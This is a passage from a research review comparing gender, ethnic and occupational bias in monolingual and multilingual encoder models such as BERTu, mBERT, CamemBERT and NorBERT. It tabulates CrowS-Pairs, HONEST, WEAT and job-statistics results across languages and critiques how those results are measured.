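Galea and Borg also had the encoders complete Maltese sentences. The table shows BERTu's five most likely completions of "[X] works as a ___", translated into English. Ġanni and Ġovanna are the Maltese equivalents of John and Jane.

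| Subject | BERTu's suggestions, likeliest first |
|---|---|
| He | doctor, teacher, carpenter, lawyer, pioneer |
| John | doctor, teacher, lawyer, messenger, clerk |
| Ġanni | carpenter, sacristan, teacher, fisherman, cook |
| She | pioneer, teacher, nurse, secretary, doctor |
| Jane | pioneer, teacher, nurse, actress, missionary |
| Ġovanna | pioneer, missionary, teacher, nurse, secretary |

"Nurse" is in all three women's lists and none of the men's. "Doctor" comes first for "he" and John but fifth for "she", and is missing from the lists for Jane and Ġovanna. "Teacher" is in all six lists. BERTu linked the English man's name with professional and clerical work and the Maltese man's name mostly with manual trades, so the language of a name can matter as well as its gender.

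Maltese verbs complicate such tests. "Works" is *jaħdem* for a man and *taħdem* for a woman, so the verb requires a masculine or feminine job word regardless of any stereotype. In another template, "He never liked ___", BERTu filled the blank with a verb ending that means "her" instead of a noun. Galea and Borg added the Maltese word for "the" to prevent this. Their published tables of job suggestions cover only BERTu, so they don't show which encoder is more biased.

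Galea and Borg's plots of word vectors compare BERTu and mBERTu. In BERTu's plot, *tabiba* (a female doctor) lies near "incompetent" and *tabib* (a male doctor) near "competent". In mBERTu's plot, "competent" lies closer to *tabiba*. For teachers, BERTu's pattern is reversed, with "professional" and "intelligent" near the feminine word and "ugly" and "cruel" near the masculine one. mBERTu again looks more even. The plots are only weak evidence that mBERTu is less biased about gender, because they cover just three pairs of job words and reduce vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort distances. Galea and Borg also call them subjective.

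### Dutch and French scores by category

Studies of Dutch and French, neither of which is a low-resource language, report gender scores separately, and their results show that an overall score can be misleading. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) adapted 1,463 of the English pairs using machine translation and two native reviewers, then tested the Dutch encoders BERTje and RobBERT, along with mBERT. Both Dutch encoders scored 54.82 overall, but on gender BERTje scored 51.53 and RobBERT scored 53.44. mBERT scored 52.43 overall and 52.29 on gender.

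Converting the percentages back into numbers of pairs makes the pattern clearer.

| Pairs | Number | BERTje chose the stereotype | RobBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 262 | 135 | 140 | 137 |
| All other kinds of bias | 1,201 | 667 | 662 | 630 |
| Total | 1,463 | 802 | 802 | 767 |

BERTje chose the stereotype in 35 more pairs than mBERT overall, but in two fewer gender pairs. The excess came mainly from pairs about nationality, social class, age, appearance and disability, so the higher overall score is not evidence that Dutch encoders have more gender bias than mBERT. The overall gap may also be due to chance, since it would be statistically significant only if the two encoders disagreed on fewer than about 22% of the pairs.

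Névéol and colleagues compared mBERT with three French encoders on 1,677 pairs, 321 of them about gender.

| Encoder | Design | Training text | All pairs | Gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT | RoBERTa | 138 GB from the web | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| FrALBERT | ALBERT | 4 GB of Wikipedia | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| FlauBERT | BERT | 71 GB from mixed sources | 53.7 | 51.7 |
| mBERT | BERT | Wikipedia in 104 languages | 50.9 | 48.0 |

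Overall, mBERT scored closest to 50, and its differences from CamemBERT and FrALBERT were significant. On gender, FlauBERT was slightly closer to 50 than mBERT, FrALBERT was about as far from 50 as mBERT, and only CamemBERT was clearly further. CamemBERT chose the stereotype in about 22 more gender pairs than mBERT. This difference would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 40% of the pairs, which is quite possible.

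The French encoders also differ greatly from one another. CamemBERT and FlauBERT are 5.6 points apart overall, twice the gap between FlauBERT and mBERT. On pairs about sexual orientation, FrALBERT scored 81.3 and CamemBERT 50.5. Whether a French encoder is more biased than mBERT therefore depends on the encoder.

The scores also depend on which pairs are used. On the pairs that French volunteers contributed, mBERT had the highest score of the four, just ahead of CamemBERT. When Strazda and Spanakis retested CamemBERT and FlauBERT in French, they got gender scores of 59.0 and 48.3 instead of 54.8 and 51.7. Their percentages fit a set of 261 gender pairs, so they probably left out the 60 that the volunteers wrote.

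The gender difference between monolingual and multilingual encoders is clearest in English. Névéol and colleagues scored BERT at 58.4 and mBERT at 46.2 on the English versions of their gender pairs, a gap too large to be due to chance. BERT leans towards the stereotype, while mBERT's score is within the range for a neutral encoder. But English is the language with the most text, and the same gap doesn't appear on the Dutch gender pairs.

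### Czech, Polish and Slovak completions

Sometimes a multilingual encoder handles a language too poorly for researchers to test its bias in that language. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) set out to compare three monolingual encoders, Czert (Czech), PolBERT (Polish) and SlovakBERT (Slovak), with mBERT and XLM-R. They used 923 sentence templates, translating 750 from an earlier Scandinavian study and writing 173 themselves, with subjects that were male, female, neutral ("this person") or non-binary.

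The multilingual encoders completed sentences poorly. For the Slovak sentence "This woman is a ___", mBERT's first three suggestions were the fragments *dr*, *sv* and *sp*. XLM-R produced real words more often, but one of its Slovak suggestions was *žena*, which gives "This woman is a woman". Martinková and colleagues judged a substantial share of the completions nonsensical or ungrammatical and scored only the monolingual encoders.

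The main measure was HONEST, the share of an encoder's completions that appear in a list of hurtful words. If an encoder supplies ten words for each of 100 templates and 67 of the 1,000 words are on the list, its score is 0.067, or 6.7%. The table gives the results for ten completions per template. The translated templates had only male and female subjects.

| Templates | Subject | SlovakBERT | Czert | PolBERT |
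|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Male | 6.7% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Handwritten | Female | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Handwritten | Neutral | 4.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Handwritten | Non-binary | 1.6% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Translated | Male | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Translated | Female | 7.3% | 10.7% | 10.5% |

The Czech and Slovak encoders gave more hurtful completions for men than for women, which Martinková and colleagues attribute to words about violence, death and illness. Czert's suggestions for "My son is a ___" included "murderer" and "sick" as well as "hero" and "police officer", while its suggestions for "My daughter is a ___" were "teacher", "actress", "grandmother", "mother" and "singer". The paper's abstract extends the finding to Polish, but PolBERT was more hurtful about women on both sets of templates. Whether a model was more hurtful about men or women did not change between five and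 twenty completions per template, though some of the gaps were very small.

An encoder with a low HONEST score can still produce hostile sentences about a group. SlovakBERT had a low score for non-binary subjects, yet it completed "Non-binary people deserve ___" with punishment, prison, criticism, death and treatment. The score relies on lists of hurtful words, which can easily miss a sentence that is hostile as a whole. The lists were also poor, and a native speaker accepted only about 73% of the entries in the Czech list as Czech words.

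Fragments such as *dr* and *sv* would rarely match a hurtful word, so mBERT might have scored very low if Martinková and colleagues had included it. It would then have looked less biased than the monolingual encoders only because it couldn't complete the sentences.

### Finnish, Indonesian and Thai

Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, tested for gender bias in three languages that such research usually leaves out. They edited the English gender pairs, replaced pronouns with names common in each country, and had 212 pairs translated into Finnish, Indonesian, Thai and German.

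They also proposed a measure that takes account of how large an encoder's preference is. For each hidden word, let *G* be a distribution that gives the correct word a probability of 1. Let *P*<sub>more</sub> and *P*<sub>less</sub> be the encoder's predictions in the more and the less stereotyped sentence. The measure is

*S* = √JSD(*P*<sub>more</sub> ‖ *G*) − √JSD(*P*<sub>less</sub> ‖ *G*)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *S* is negative if the encoder predicts the hidden word better in the more stereotyped sentence. Steinborn and colleagues averaged *S* over the words in each pair and then over all pairs.

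| Language | mBERT, CrowS-Pairs | XLM-R, CrowS-Pairs | mBERT, *S* × 1,000 | XLM-R, *S* × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 44 | 51 | −0.2 ± 2 | −3 ± 2 |
| Indonesian | 46 | 51 | −3 ± 1 | −4 ± 2 |
| Thai | 60 | 57 | −4 ± 2 | −4 ± 2 |
| German | 57 | 51 | −1 ± 2 | −2 ± 2 |
| English | 57 | 62 | −0.05 ± 1 | −1 ± 2 |

Each CrowS-Pairs score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the figures after ± are the standard errors of *S*. Steinborn and colleagues interpret the negative values of *S* as a sign of bias in all five languages. The evidence is reasonably good for Thai and Indonesian, but the Finnish and German values are within two standard errors of zero. In Indonesian, however, mBERT's CrowS-Pairs score indicates a preference for the less stereotyped sentences.

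Steinborn and colleagues tested only multilingual encoders in Indonesian and Thai, so their results don't show whether a monolingual encoder would be better in those languages. They compared the two kinds only on the original English pairs, with all nine categories together. The three monolingual encoders scored between 60.5 and 67.0, while XLM-R scored 57.1 and mBERT 53.6. The encoders ranked in a similar order on their new measure, so the English result doesn't depend on counting every preference equally.

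### Ethnic bias in eight languages

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for multilingual encoders concerns ethnic bias. Ahn and Oh (2021, *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*) used templates such as "A person from ___ is an enemy", with 30 countries and 70 attributes. As in the log probability bias score, they divided each country's probability with the attribute visible by its probability with the attribute hidden, giving a ratio *P*′. Their Categorical Bias score is the variance of log *P*′ across the countries, averaged over all templates and attributes. It is 0 if each attribute changes every country's probability by the same factor.

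Monolingual encoders reflected local history. For "enemy", the Korean BERT ranked Japan first, while the English BERT ranked America first and Iraq second. Ahn and Oh expected training on many languages to balance out such national prejudices. The second and third columns below show results for the released encoders, and the last two show results after Ahn and Oh tried to reduce the bias.

| Language | Monolingual BERT | mBERT | mBERT with further training | Monolingual BERT aligned to English |
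|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | – |
| German | 5.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| Spanish | 12.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 9.9 |
| Turkish | 8.3 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 65.4 | 208.3 | 21.7 | 43.7 |
| Korean | 15.3 | 392.9 | 261.2 | 5.6 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 85.4 | 28.7 | 1.2 |
| Greek | 16.1 | 1,006.5 | 339.6 | 6.6 |

mBERT scored lower than the monolingual encoder in English, German and Spanish, and higher in the other five languages. Ahn and Oh connect the high scores for Korean and Turkish with mBERT's weakness in languages that have less text, though Chinese doesn't fit that explanation well.

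Some of the scores are too large to be stereotypes in any ordinary sense. The Korean variance of 393 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 on a logarithmic scale, so an attribute would typically change one country's probability relative to another's by a factor of hundreds of millions. A more likely cause is that the score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in a country's name, so when a name splits into several tokens, poor predictions of word fragments can produce enormous swings. If so, weak competence raises the score on this test, whereas on CrowS-Pairs it tends to push the score towards 50.

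For the languages where mBERT didn't help, Ahn and Oh tried aligning the monolingual encoder with the English one, which had the lowest score. For Korean, for example, they used translated sentences to calculate a rotation that maps the Korean encoder's vectors onto the vectors of matching English words. They then kept the encoder and the rotation fixed and used Korean text to retrain the layer that predicts hidden words.

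This lowered the Korean score from 15.3 to 5.6, but most of the drop came from the retraining. Retraining without alignment gave 7.0, and retraining with a random rotation gave 6.1, so the alignment to English seems to have contributed little.

Further training mBERT on text in each language greatly lowered its score in Turkish and Chinese, to below that of the monolingual encoder, even after that encoder had the same kind of extra training. mBERTu had similar extra training in Maltese, which is another reason not to treat it as a stand-in for mBERT.

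### Results side by side

The table shows the direction of each comparison. "Unclear" means the difference is small enough to be due to chance or depends on which monolingual encoder is used.

| Language | Encoders compared | Measure | More biased | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | BERTu, mBERTu | CrowS-Pairs, nine categories | Monolingual | Galea and Borg |
| Maltese | BERTu, mBERTu | SEAT, gender | Neither | Galea and Borg |
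| English | BERT, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, nine categories | Monolingual | Galea and Borg |
| English | BERT, mBERT | SEAT, gender | Multilingual | Galea and Borg |
| English | BERT, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Monolingual | Névéol and colleagues |
| French | Three French encoders, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, nine categories and "other" | Monolingual, but unclear for FlauBERT | Névéol and colleagues |
| French | Three French encoders, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Unclear | Névéol and colleagues |
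| Dutch | BERTje, RobBERT, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, nine categories | Unclear, monolingual scores higher | Strazda and Spanakis |
| Dutch | BERTje, RobBERT, mBERT | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Unclear | Strazda and Spanakis |
| English, German, Spanish | Monolingual BERTs, mBERT | Categorical Bias, ethnic | Monolingual | Ahn and Oh |
| Turkish, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Greek | Monolingual BERTs, mBERT | Categorical Bias, ethnic | Multilingual | Ahn and Oh |
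| Czech, Polish, Slovak | Monolingual encoders scored | HONEST, gender | No comparison | Martinková and colleagues |
| Finnish, Indonesian, Thai | mBERT and XLM-R only | CrowS-Pairs and *S*, gender | No comparison | Steinborn and colleagues |

Even where the direction is clear, these comparisons can't establish that the number of languages causes the difference. CamemBERT and mBERT also differ in design, amount of training text and its source (the web for CamemBERT, Wikipedia for mBERT), and any of these could affect bias. English RoBERTa scores higher than English BERT on CrowS-Pairs overall, though both are monolingual. Névéol and colleagues make the same point about the French encoders, which differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

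BERTu and mBERTu are better matched, because they share a basic design and a Maltese corpus. But mBERTu trained on Maltese for a quarter as many steps, with a vocabulary made mostly for other languages. Its lower CrowS-Pairs score might come from its pretraining on 104 languages or from less training on Maltese. Only one copy of each model has been released, and retraining BERTu from different random weights might change its score by a point or more.

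Whatever their cause, the scores can still help someone choose between these two encoders, but they are much less useful for predicting how a new multilingual encoder would compare with a monolingual one in another small language.

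## Comparisons with job statistics and human associations

CrowS-Pairs treats an encoder with no preference between women and men as ideal. Other researchers compare an encoder's predictions with an outside record, such as the share of women in each job or people's answers to a survey. Linking nursing with women, which CrowS-Pairs counts as bias, can therefore be correct under this second approach. Monolingual encoders often match these records better than multilingual ones, though the evidence is stronger for job statistics than for human associations.

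### Norwegian jobs

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2022), in *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, used data from Norway's statistics bureau on the percentages of women and men in 418 occupations. They tested four Norwegian encoders and two multilingual ones, mBERT and XLM-R, on five tasks. Two tasks hide the pronoun, as in "___ is a doctor" and "___ works as a doctor", and compare the probabilities of *hun* ("she") and *han* ("he"). The other three hide the job in the templates "[name] is a doctor", "[name] works as a doctor" and "the doctor [name]", and compare its probability next to women's and men's names.

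For each job, Touileb and colleagues turned the two probabilities into a percentage:

female share = *P*(female) / (*P*(female) + *P*(male))

A job counts as female if this share is above 50% and male if it is below. They applied the same rule to the official figures and calculated an F1 score for each gender. For women, F1 combines the proportion of jobs labelled female by the encoder that have a female majority with the proportion of female-majority jobs that the encoder labels female. The table shows the average of the women's and men's F1 scores. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

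| Encoder | "She/he is a" | "She/he works as a" | "[Name] is a" | "[Name] works as a" | "The [job] [name]", clearly gendered jobs | "The [job] [name]", balanced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| NorBERT2 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| NB-BERT | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| NB-BERT Large | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
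| mBERT | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| XLM-R | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The last task uses only 137 clearly gendered jobs, in which one gender makes up at least 75% of workers, and 49 balanced jobs, in which the two genders' shares differ by at most 10 percentage points. On the clearly gendered jobs, all four Norwegian encoders scored at least 0.20 higher than either multilingual encoder.

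mBERT did especially badly on jobs that women mostly do. With "works as a" and a hidden pronoun, its F1 score was 0.76 for male-majority jobs but 0.07 for female-majority ones, because it preferred "he" for almost every job. NB-BERT Large scored 0.87 and 0.77.

The Norwegian encoders did not always score higher than the multilingual ones. NorBERT scored below XLM-R on both of the full-list tasks with names, and below mBERT on one of them. Its training data had about 2 billion words, compared with 15 billion for NorBERT2 and 18.5 billion for NB-BERT, so the amount of Norwegian text may matter as well as the number of languages. Scores also depended on wording. Replacing "is a" with "works as a" after a name lowered NorBERT's score from 0.60 to 0.35 but raised NB-BERT's from 0.70 to 0.80.

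Touileb and colleagues concluded that none of the encoders represents balanced jobs correctly. The F1 scores are poor evidence for this, because the method labels even balanced jobs as female or male. Norwegian doctors are 51.6% women, so an encoder that gives women a 49% share counts as wrong, while one that gives them 99% counts as right. A chart of ten hand-picked jobs is more informative. Four of the jobs are balanced (diplomat, doctor, associate professor and judge), and none of the six encoders came near the official proportions for all four. The two multilingual encoders were the closest for doctor, and NorBERT was the closest for diplomat and associate professor.

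### The workforce as it is, or equal treatment

Whether a close match counts as accuracy or bias depends on what people use the encoder for. Most Norwegian nurses are women, and Touileb and colleagues argue that an encoder that reflects this may do no harm in itself. But a recruitment system that used the same association to reject male applicants would be very harmful, since the share of women among nurses is no reason to doubt that a particular man is a good nurse.

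In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023), the same researchers, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, later scored models against both a descriptive standard, the workforce as it is, and a normative one, equal treatment of women and men. They sorted jobs into three groups: more than 55% women, more than 55% men, and balanced (45% to 55% of each). A model's descriptive score is the percentage of jobs it puts in the same group as the official statistics, and its normative score is the percentage it puts in the balanced group.

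Health secretaries in Norway, for example, are 98.8% women. The table shows how four invented predictions for this job would fare.

| Model's share for women | Descriptive standard | Normative standard |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Meets | Fails |
| 60% | Meets | Fails |
| 50% | Fails | Meets |
| 20% | Fails | Fails |

No prediction can meet both standards for this job. For doctors, a prediction of 50% would meet both, because the profession is balanced. The groups are also broad, so a prediction of 60% gets the same descriptive credit as one of 97%, although it is much further from the truth.

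Touileb and colleagues applied these scores to ten monolingual models of English, French and Norwegian. The four Norwegian encoders fell well short of both standards, scoring between 34.7 and 40.9 on the descriptive one and between 3.2 and 18.6 on the normative one.

A model can get a respectable descriptive score even if it barely distinguishes between jobs. The large version of RoBERTa, an English encoder, scored 34.6 on British jobs. All of its matches were jobs that women dominate, and it put no job in the balanced group. An encoder that labelled every job female would produce the same pattern. BERT's large version scored 40.4, only about six points higher.

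The 2023 results also differ from the earlier ones on which jobs the Norwegian encoders get right. In 2022, with the template "she/he is a", NorBERT2 did better on male-majority jobs (0.83) than on female-majority ones (0.63). In 2023, the researchers used 28 gendered subjects, such as "the aunt" and "the brothers", with six verb phrases. With these templates, female-dominated jobs accounted for 33.6 points of NorBERT2's descriptive score and male-dominated jobs for only 0.9. The wording of the templates seems to have changed which gender the encoder favoured.

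How biased a multilingual encoder looks can also depend on the standard used. mBERT scored closer to 50 than any of the three French encoders on the full French version of CrowS-Pairs, which makes it look less biased. But it was usually the least accurate of the six encoders when compared with Norwegian job statistics. The languages and tests differ, so these results don't prove that one causes the other, but the same set of predictions could produce both.

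Suppose an encoder gives "he" three times the probability of "she" for every job. It will match the job statistics badly, because it gets every female-majority job wrong. But the log probability bias score removes an encoder's general preference for one pronoun, so if the encoder also favors "he" three to one when the job is hidden, the score will show no gender bias about jobs. The encoder would still suggest "he" for a midwife, so a neutral score doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

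### Masculine job titles in Icelandic

Grammatical gender makes it harder to compare an encoder's predictions with job statistics in Icelandic. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson (2024), in *Gendered Grammar or Ingrained Bias?*, tested five encoders on 394 job titles, of which 381 are grammatically masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. Women who enter a traditionally male job usually take its masculine title. An encoder might therefore predict "he" because the title is masculine, because most people in the job are men, or for both reasons.

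Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson hid the pronoun in "___ is a [job]" and calculated the share of the probability that went to *hún* ("she") rather than *hann* ("he"). They sorted the job titles by hand into the categories for which Statistics Iceland publishes figures, then compared each category's average with the actual share of women in those jobs between 2014 and 2022.

| Encoder | Training | Correlation (*p*-value) | Rank correlation (*p*-value) |
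|---|---|---|---|
| IceBERT | Icelandic | 0.40 (0.056) | 0.36 (0.086) |
| IceBERT-ic3 | Icelandic | 0.46 (0.025) | 0.42 (0.041) |
| IceBERT-igc | Icelandic | 0.50 (0.012) | 0.33 (0.110) |
| IceBERT-xlmr-ic3 | Multilingual, then Icelandic | 0.52 (0.010) | 0.45 (0.027) |
| ScandiBERT | Icelandic and four other Nordic languages | 0.49 (0.016) | 0.58 (0.003) |

The encoders that had trained on other languages matched the job statistics at least as well as those trained only on Icelandic, but the differences are too small to rank them. The *p*-values imply that there were about 24 job categories, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.52 is roughly 0.15 to 0.76.

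A correlation also measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the real figures, not whether they are too low overall. IceBERT-xlmr-ic3 had the highest ordinary correlation but gave "she" an average share of only about 22%, compared with about 31% for the other models. It rated "he" more likely than "she" for all 43 managerial titles ending in *-stjóri* ("boss"), while ScandiBERT rated "she" more likely for 25 of them.

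General language use probably explains part of this lean towards "he". Three of the encoders were trained at least partly on the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, in which masculine singular pronouns are twice as common as feminine ones. But grammatical gender alone can't explain why an encoder's results differ between two masculine titles. All five encoders favoured "she" for nurses, although the title *hjúkrunarfræðingur* is masculine. The figure for "she" was 92% in IceBERT-igc and between 68% and 87% in the others. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson assume that more than 90% of nurses are women, so the encoders' figures were at most slightly too high.

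University jobs show a similar effect. All five encoders gave "he" a probability of at least 80% for a full professor, but most gave "she" a higher probability for lower-ranking posts, whose titles are also masculine. The parts of a compound word may also affect the choice of pronoun. The encoders tended to pair titles ending in *-maður* ("man") with "he", though IceBERT-ic3 gave "she" 64% for *alþingismaður*, a member of parliament.

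Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson also put a sentence such as "This is [name]" before the template, so the pronoun should match the name's gender. After men's names, ScandiBERT predicted "he" nearly every time, but names had much less effect on the predictions of IceBERT and IceBERT-ic3. For midwife, nun and two other feminine titles, every encoder still favored "she" after a man's name. Grammar and stereotype both favor "she" for these jobs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

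### Human associations in 24 languages

Job statistics cover only paid work, but WEAT can also test other associations that people hold, including harmless ones such as a preference for flowers over insects. Mukherjee and colleagues used WEATHub, their set of word lists in 24 languages, to compare multilingual encoders with monolingual ones where these existed. They concluded that monolingual encoders reflect human biases more closely.

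The table shows some of their results for DistilmBERT, a compressed version of mBERT. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant in the direction shown.

| Language | Association tested | DistilmBERT | Monolingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.08 | 0.69* |
| Turkish | Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | −0.16 | 0.53* |
| Thai | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.06* | −0.63* |
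| Chinese | Men and career, women and family | 0.91* | 0.45 |
| Chinese | Men and mathematics, women and the arts | 0.96* | 1.11* |
| Chinese | Men and science, women and the arts | 0.94* | 0.98* |

The Turkish results fit the conclusion best. Most people presumably prefer flowers to insects and instruments to weapons, and only the monolingual encoder had these associations. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, likewise found that such harmless associations were generally weaker in multilingual encoders.

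In Thai, the monolingual and multilingual encoders give conflicting results on whether insects or flowers are more pleasant. Mukherjee and colleagues trusted the monolingual encoder because some insects are a delicacy in Thailand. But their Thai annotator described eating insects as common without saying that people like them. This is weak evidence that Thai speakers find insects more pleasant than flowers.

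The gender results don't consistently favour monolingual encoders either. In Chinese, DistilmBERT had the larger effect for career and family, and the two encoders' effects were close for science. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that a monolingual Tagalog encoder linked mathematics with women and the arts with men, and their Tagalog annotator agreed. This reversal would require a significantly negative effect size, but the appendix table they cite lists ten effect sizes for the test and none is significantly negative. One is significantly positive, at 0.84.

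Among Indian languages, DistilmBERT had larger effects than the monolingual encoder on most tests in Punjabi and Telugu, but smaller ones in Urdu. IndicBERT, which was trained on twelve major Indian languages, generally had the smallest effects. A larger effect isn't necessarily closer to what people think. Testing that would require reaction times or survey answers from speakers of each language. Mukherjee and colleagues relied on remarks from their annotators, sometimes just one per language.

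Few of the results were statistically significant, and Mukherjee and colleagues call WEAT an inconsistent measure. Their data show that monolingual and multilingual encoders can have different associations, but are weak evidence about which kind of encoder is closer to human associations.

### Age, disability and nationality in Norwegian

Some stereotypes have no obvious official record to check them against. *Ableism, Ageism, Gender, and Nationality bias in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Sjåvik and Touileb, 2025) tested six models on 5,875 Norwegian sentences about age, disability and nationality. About a third of the sentences referred to women, a third to men and a third to neither. Each sentence had a blank with three possible answers, one positive, one negative and one neutral. In some sentences the blank replaced a trait of the person described, and in others it replaced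 the person who had a given trait.

Two of the models, NB-BERT and NorBERT3, are encoders. When choosing traits, NB-BERT picked the positive one 23 percentage points more often for people aged 25 to 35 than for people aged 60 to 70. For NorBERT3, the gap was 17 points. NB-BERT also favoured people from the 15 richest countries over people from the 15 poorest by 17 points, and NorBERT3 did so by 11. NB-BERT chose positive traits 8 points more often for people without disabilities, while NorBERT3 chose them 14 points more often for people with disabilities.

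Gender made less difference. Neither encoder showed a significant correlation between a female subject and a positive answer. The four generative models' eight correlations were weak when the prompt had no worked example, the strongest being 0.06, and two were significant. Five were significant when the prompt included one.

The paper compares Norwegian models with two multilingual ones, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are text generators rather than encoders. The two Norwegian generative models were less biased overall than these, but their developers had built them on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 rather than training them on Norwegian alone. The results therefore don't show whether a monolingual encoder is more biased than a multilingual one.

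Sjåvik and Touileb note that some associations might reflect real trends, but argue that reproducing them still risks reinforcing stereotypes. They didn't compare the answers with any outside data. Reliable records of traits such as friendliness and creativity are hard to imagine, so the descriptive standard is much less useful for traits than for jobs.

### Newer comparisons with generative models

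Recent comparisons with job statistics have mostly used generative models and translation systems. Murillo and colleagues compared the Spanish and French translations of gender-neutral Basque job titles with figures from the Basque public employment service. Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, matched the figures better than Llama 3.1 did. For Spanish, the large and small versions of Latxa had correlations of 0.41 and 0.27, compared with 0.22 and 0.07 for Llama 3.1.

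NLLB-200, which translates 200 languages, and GPT-5 also achieved a good match without specialising in Basque, reaching 0.44 and 0.49 respectively. But every system used masculine forms too often. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, yet Murillo and colleagues' bias score for this job implies that about 85% of the Spanish translations were masculine. Spanish uses the masculine by default, so grammar may account for some of the excess.

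Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. They then asked eight generative models the same questions. The five general-purpose models' answers correlated with the survey responses at 0.81 on average.

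The match got worse when Kazemi and colleagues asked the models for scripts and other media about a person in each role, without mentioning gender. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the results were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers. This shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant for English prompts outside the United States. A model can therefore answer accurately about who does a job and still write mostly about men, and testing only in English may miss this bias.

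Across 12 jobs, the correlation between the survey and the official statistics was 0.95 in the United States but only 0.42 in India, where it was not statistically significant. For the five formal-sector jobs in India, the correlation was 0.89. Kazemi and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to informal work, in which official surveys undercount women. A model that closely matched India's official figures could be reproducing that undercount.

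## Experiments that train monolingual and multilingual models under matched conditions

Two research teams have trained monolingual and multilingual models to compare bias under similar conditions, and they reached different conclusions. Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, found that pretraining an encoder on five languages instead of one had no consistent effect on bias. Nie and colleagues trained generative models and concluded that the multilingual one was less biased in all five of their languages. Neither team used a truly low-resource language, since even Hebrew, which comes closest, has far more text than Maltese.

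### What has to stay the same

Released models, even the two Maltese encoders that Galea and Borg tested, differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of multilingual training. To isolate it, researchers have to train the monolingual and multilingual models themselves, with the same architecture, size, text sources and training recipe.

The amount of text is harder to match, because a multilingual model cannot train on both the same total amount of text as a monolingual model and the same amount in the language they share. Suppose a monolingual model trains on 10 billion words of Italian, and researchers compare it with a model trained equally on five languages. If the multilingual model also gets 10 billion words in total, only 2 billion of them are Italian. If it gets 10 billion words of Italian, it trains on 50 billion words overall.

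Experiments that match the total amount of training text show the effect of splitting a fixed amount between languages, while those that match the amount per language show the effect of keeping all the text in one language and adding others. The second design is usually closer to the choice developers face when working with a small language, because text is scarce and they are unlikely to discard four-fifths of it.

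Vocabulary is a similar problem because a model of five languages needs a longer list of tokens, which adds weights. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) treats vocabulary as a separate factor. It compares bilingual models using four tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) with monolingual models trained on the same amount of text in the target language. Dividing the vocabulary more fairly made the models' internal representations of the two languages more alike but had little effect on how much one language helped with the other. These experiments measured how well the models predict text and did not measure bias.

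Two models can also differ just because they started from different random weights. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) accounted for this when comparing 40 small generative models, some trained only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and compared each bilingual model with an English-only one. They then subtracted the average difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds.

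The median difference that remained was 0.16 when both models had seen the same amount of English, and 0.53 when they had trained for the same total number of steps. When the models had no English documents in common, the differences were 0.18 and 0.32, respectively. The apparent effect of a second language therefore depends heavily on what researchers match. The contrasts include mother versus father, but the study measured shifts in representation, not gender bias.

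The table shows which conditions the two bias experiments matched. Levy and colleagues trained two multilingual encoders, one on all their text and one on a smaller sample.

| Compared with the monolingual model | Levy and colleagues, all text | Levy and colleagues, reduced text | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Same | Same | Same |
| Total text | Five times as much | Same | Same |
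| Text per language | Same | One-fifth | One-fifth |
| Vocabulary | 121,806 tokens against 30,522 | 121,806 tokens against 30,522 | 100,352 tokens against 32,768 |

The multilingual models are also larger because they have larger vocabularies. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the difference is about 200 million weights out of 2.8 billion. Levy and colleagues report 110 million weights for all their encoders, but if the encoders use BERT's usual 768-dimensional vectors, the larger vocabulary would add about 70 million.

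### Pretraining an encoder on one language or five

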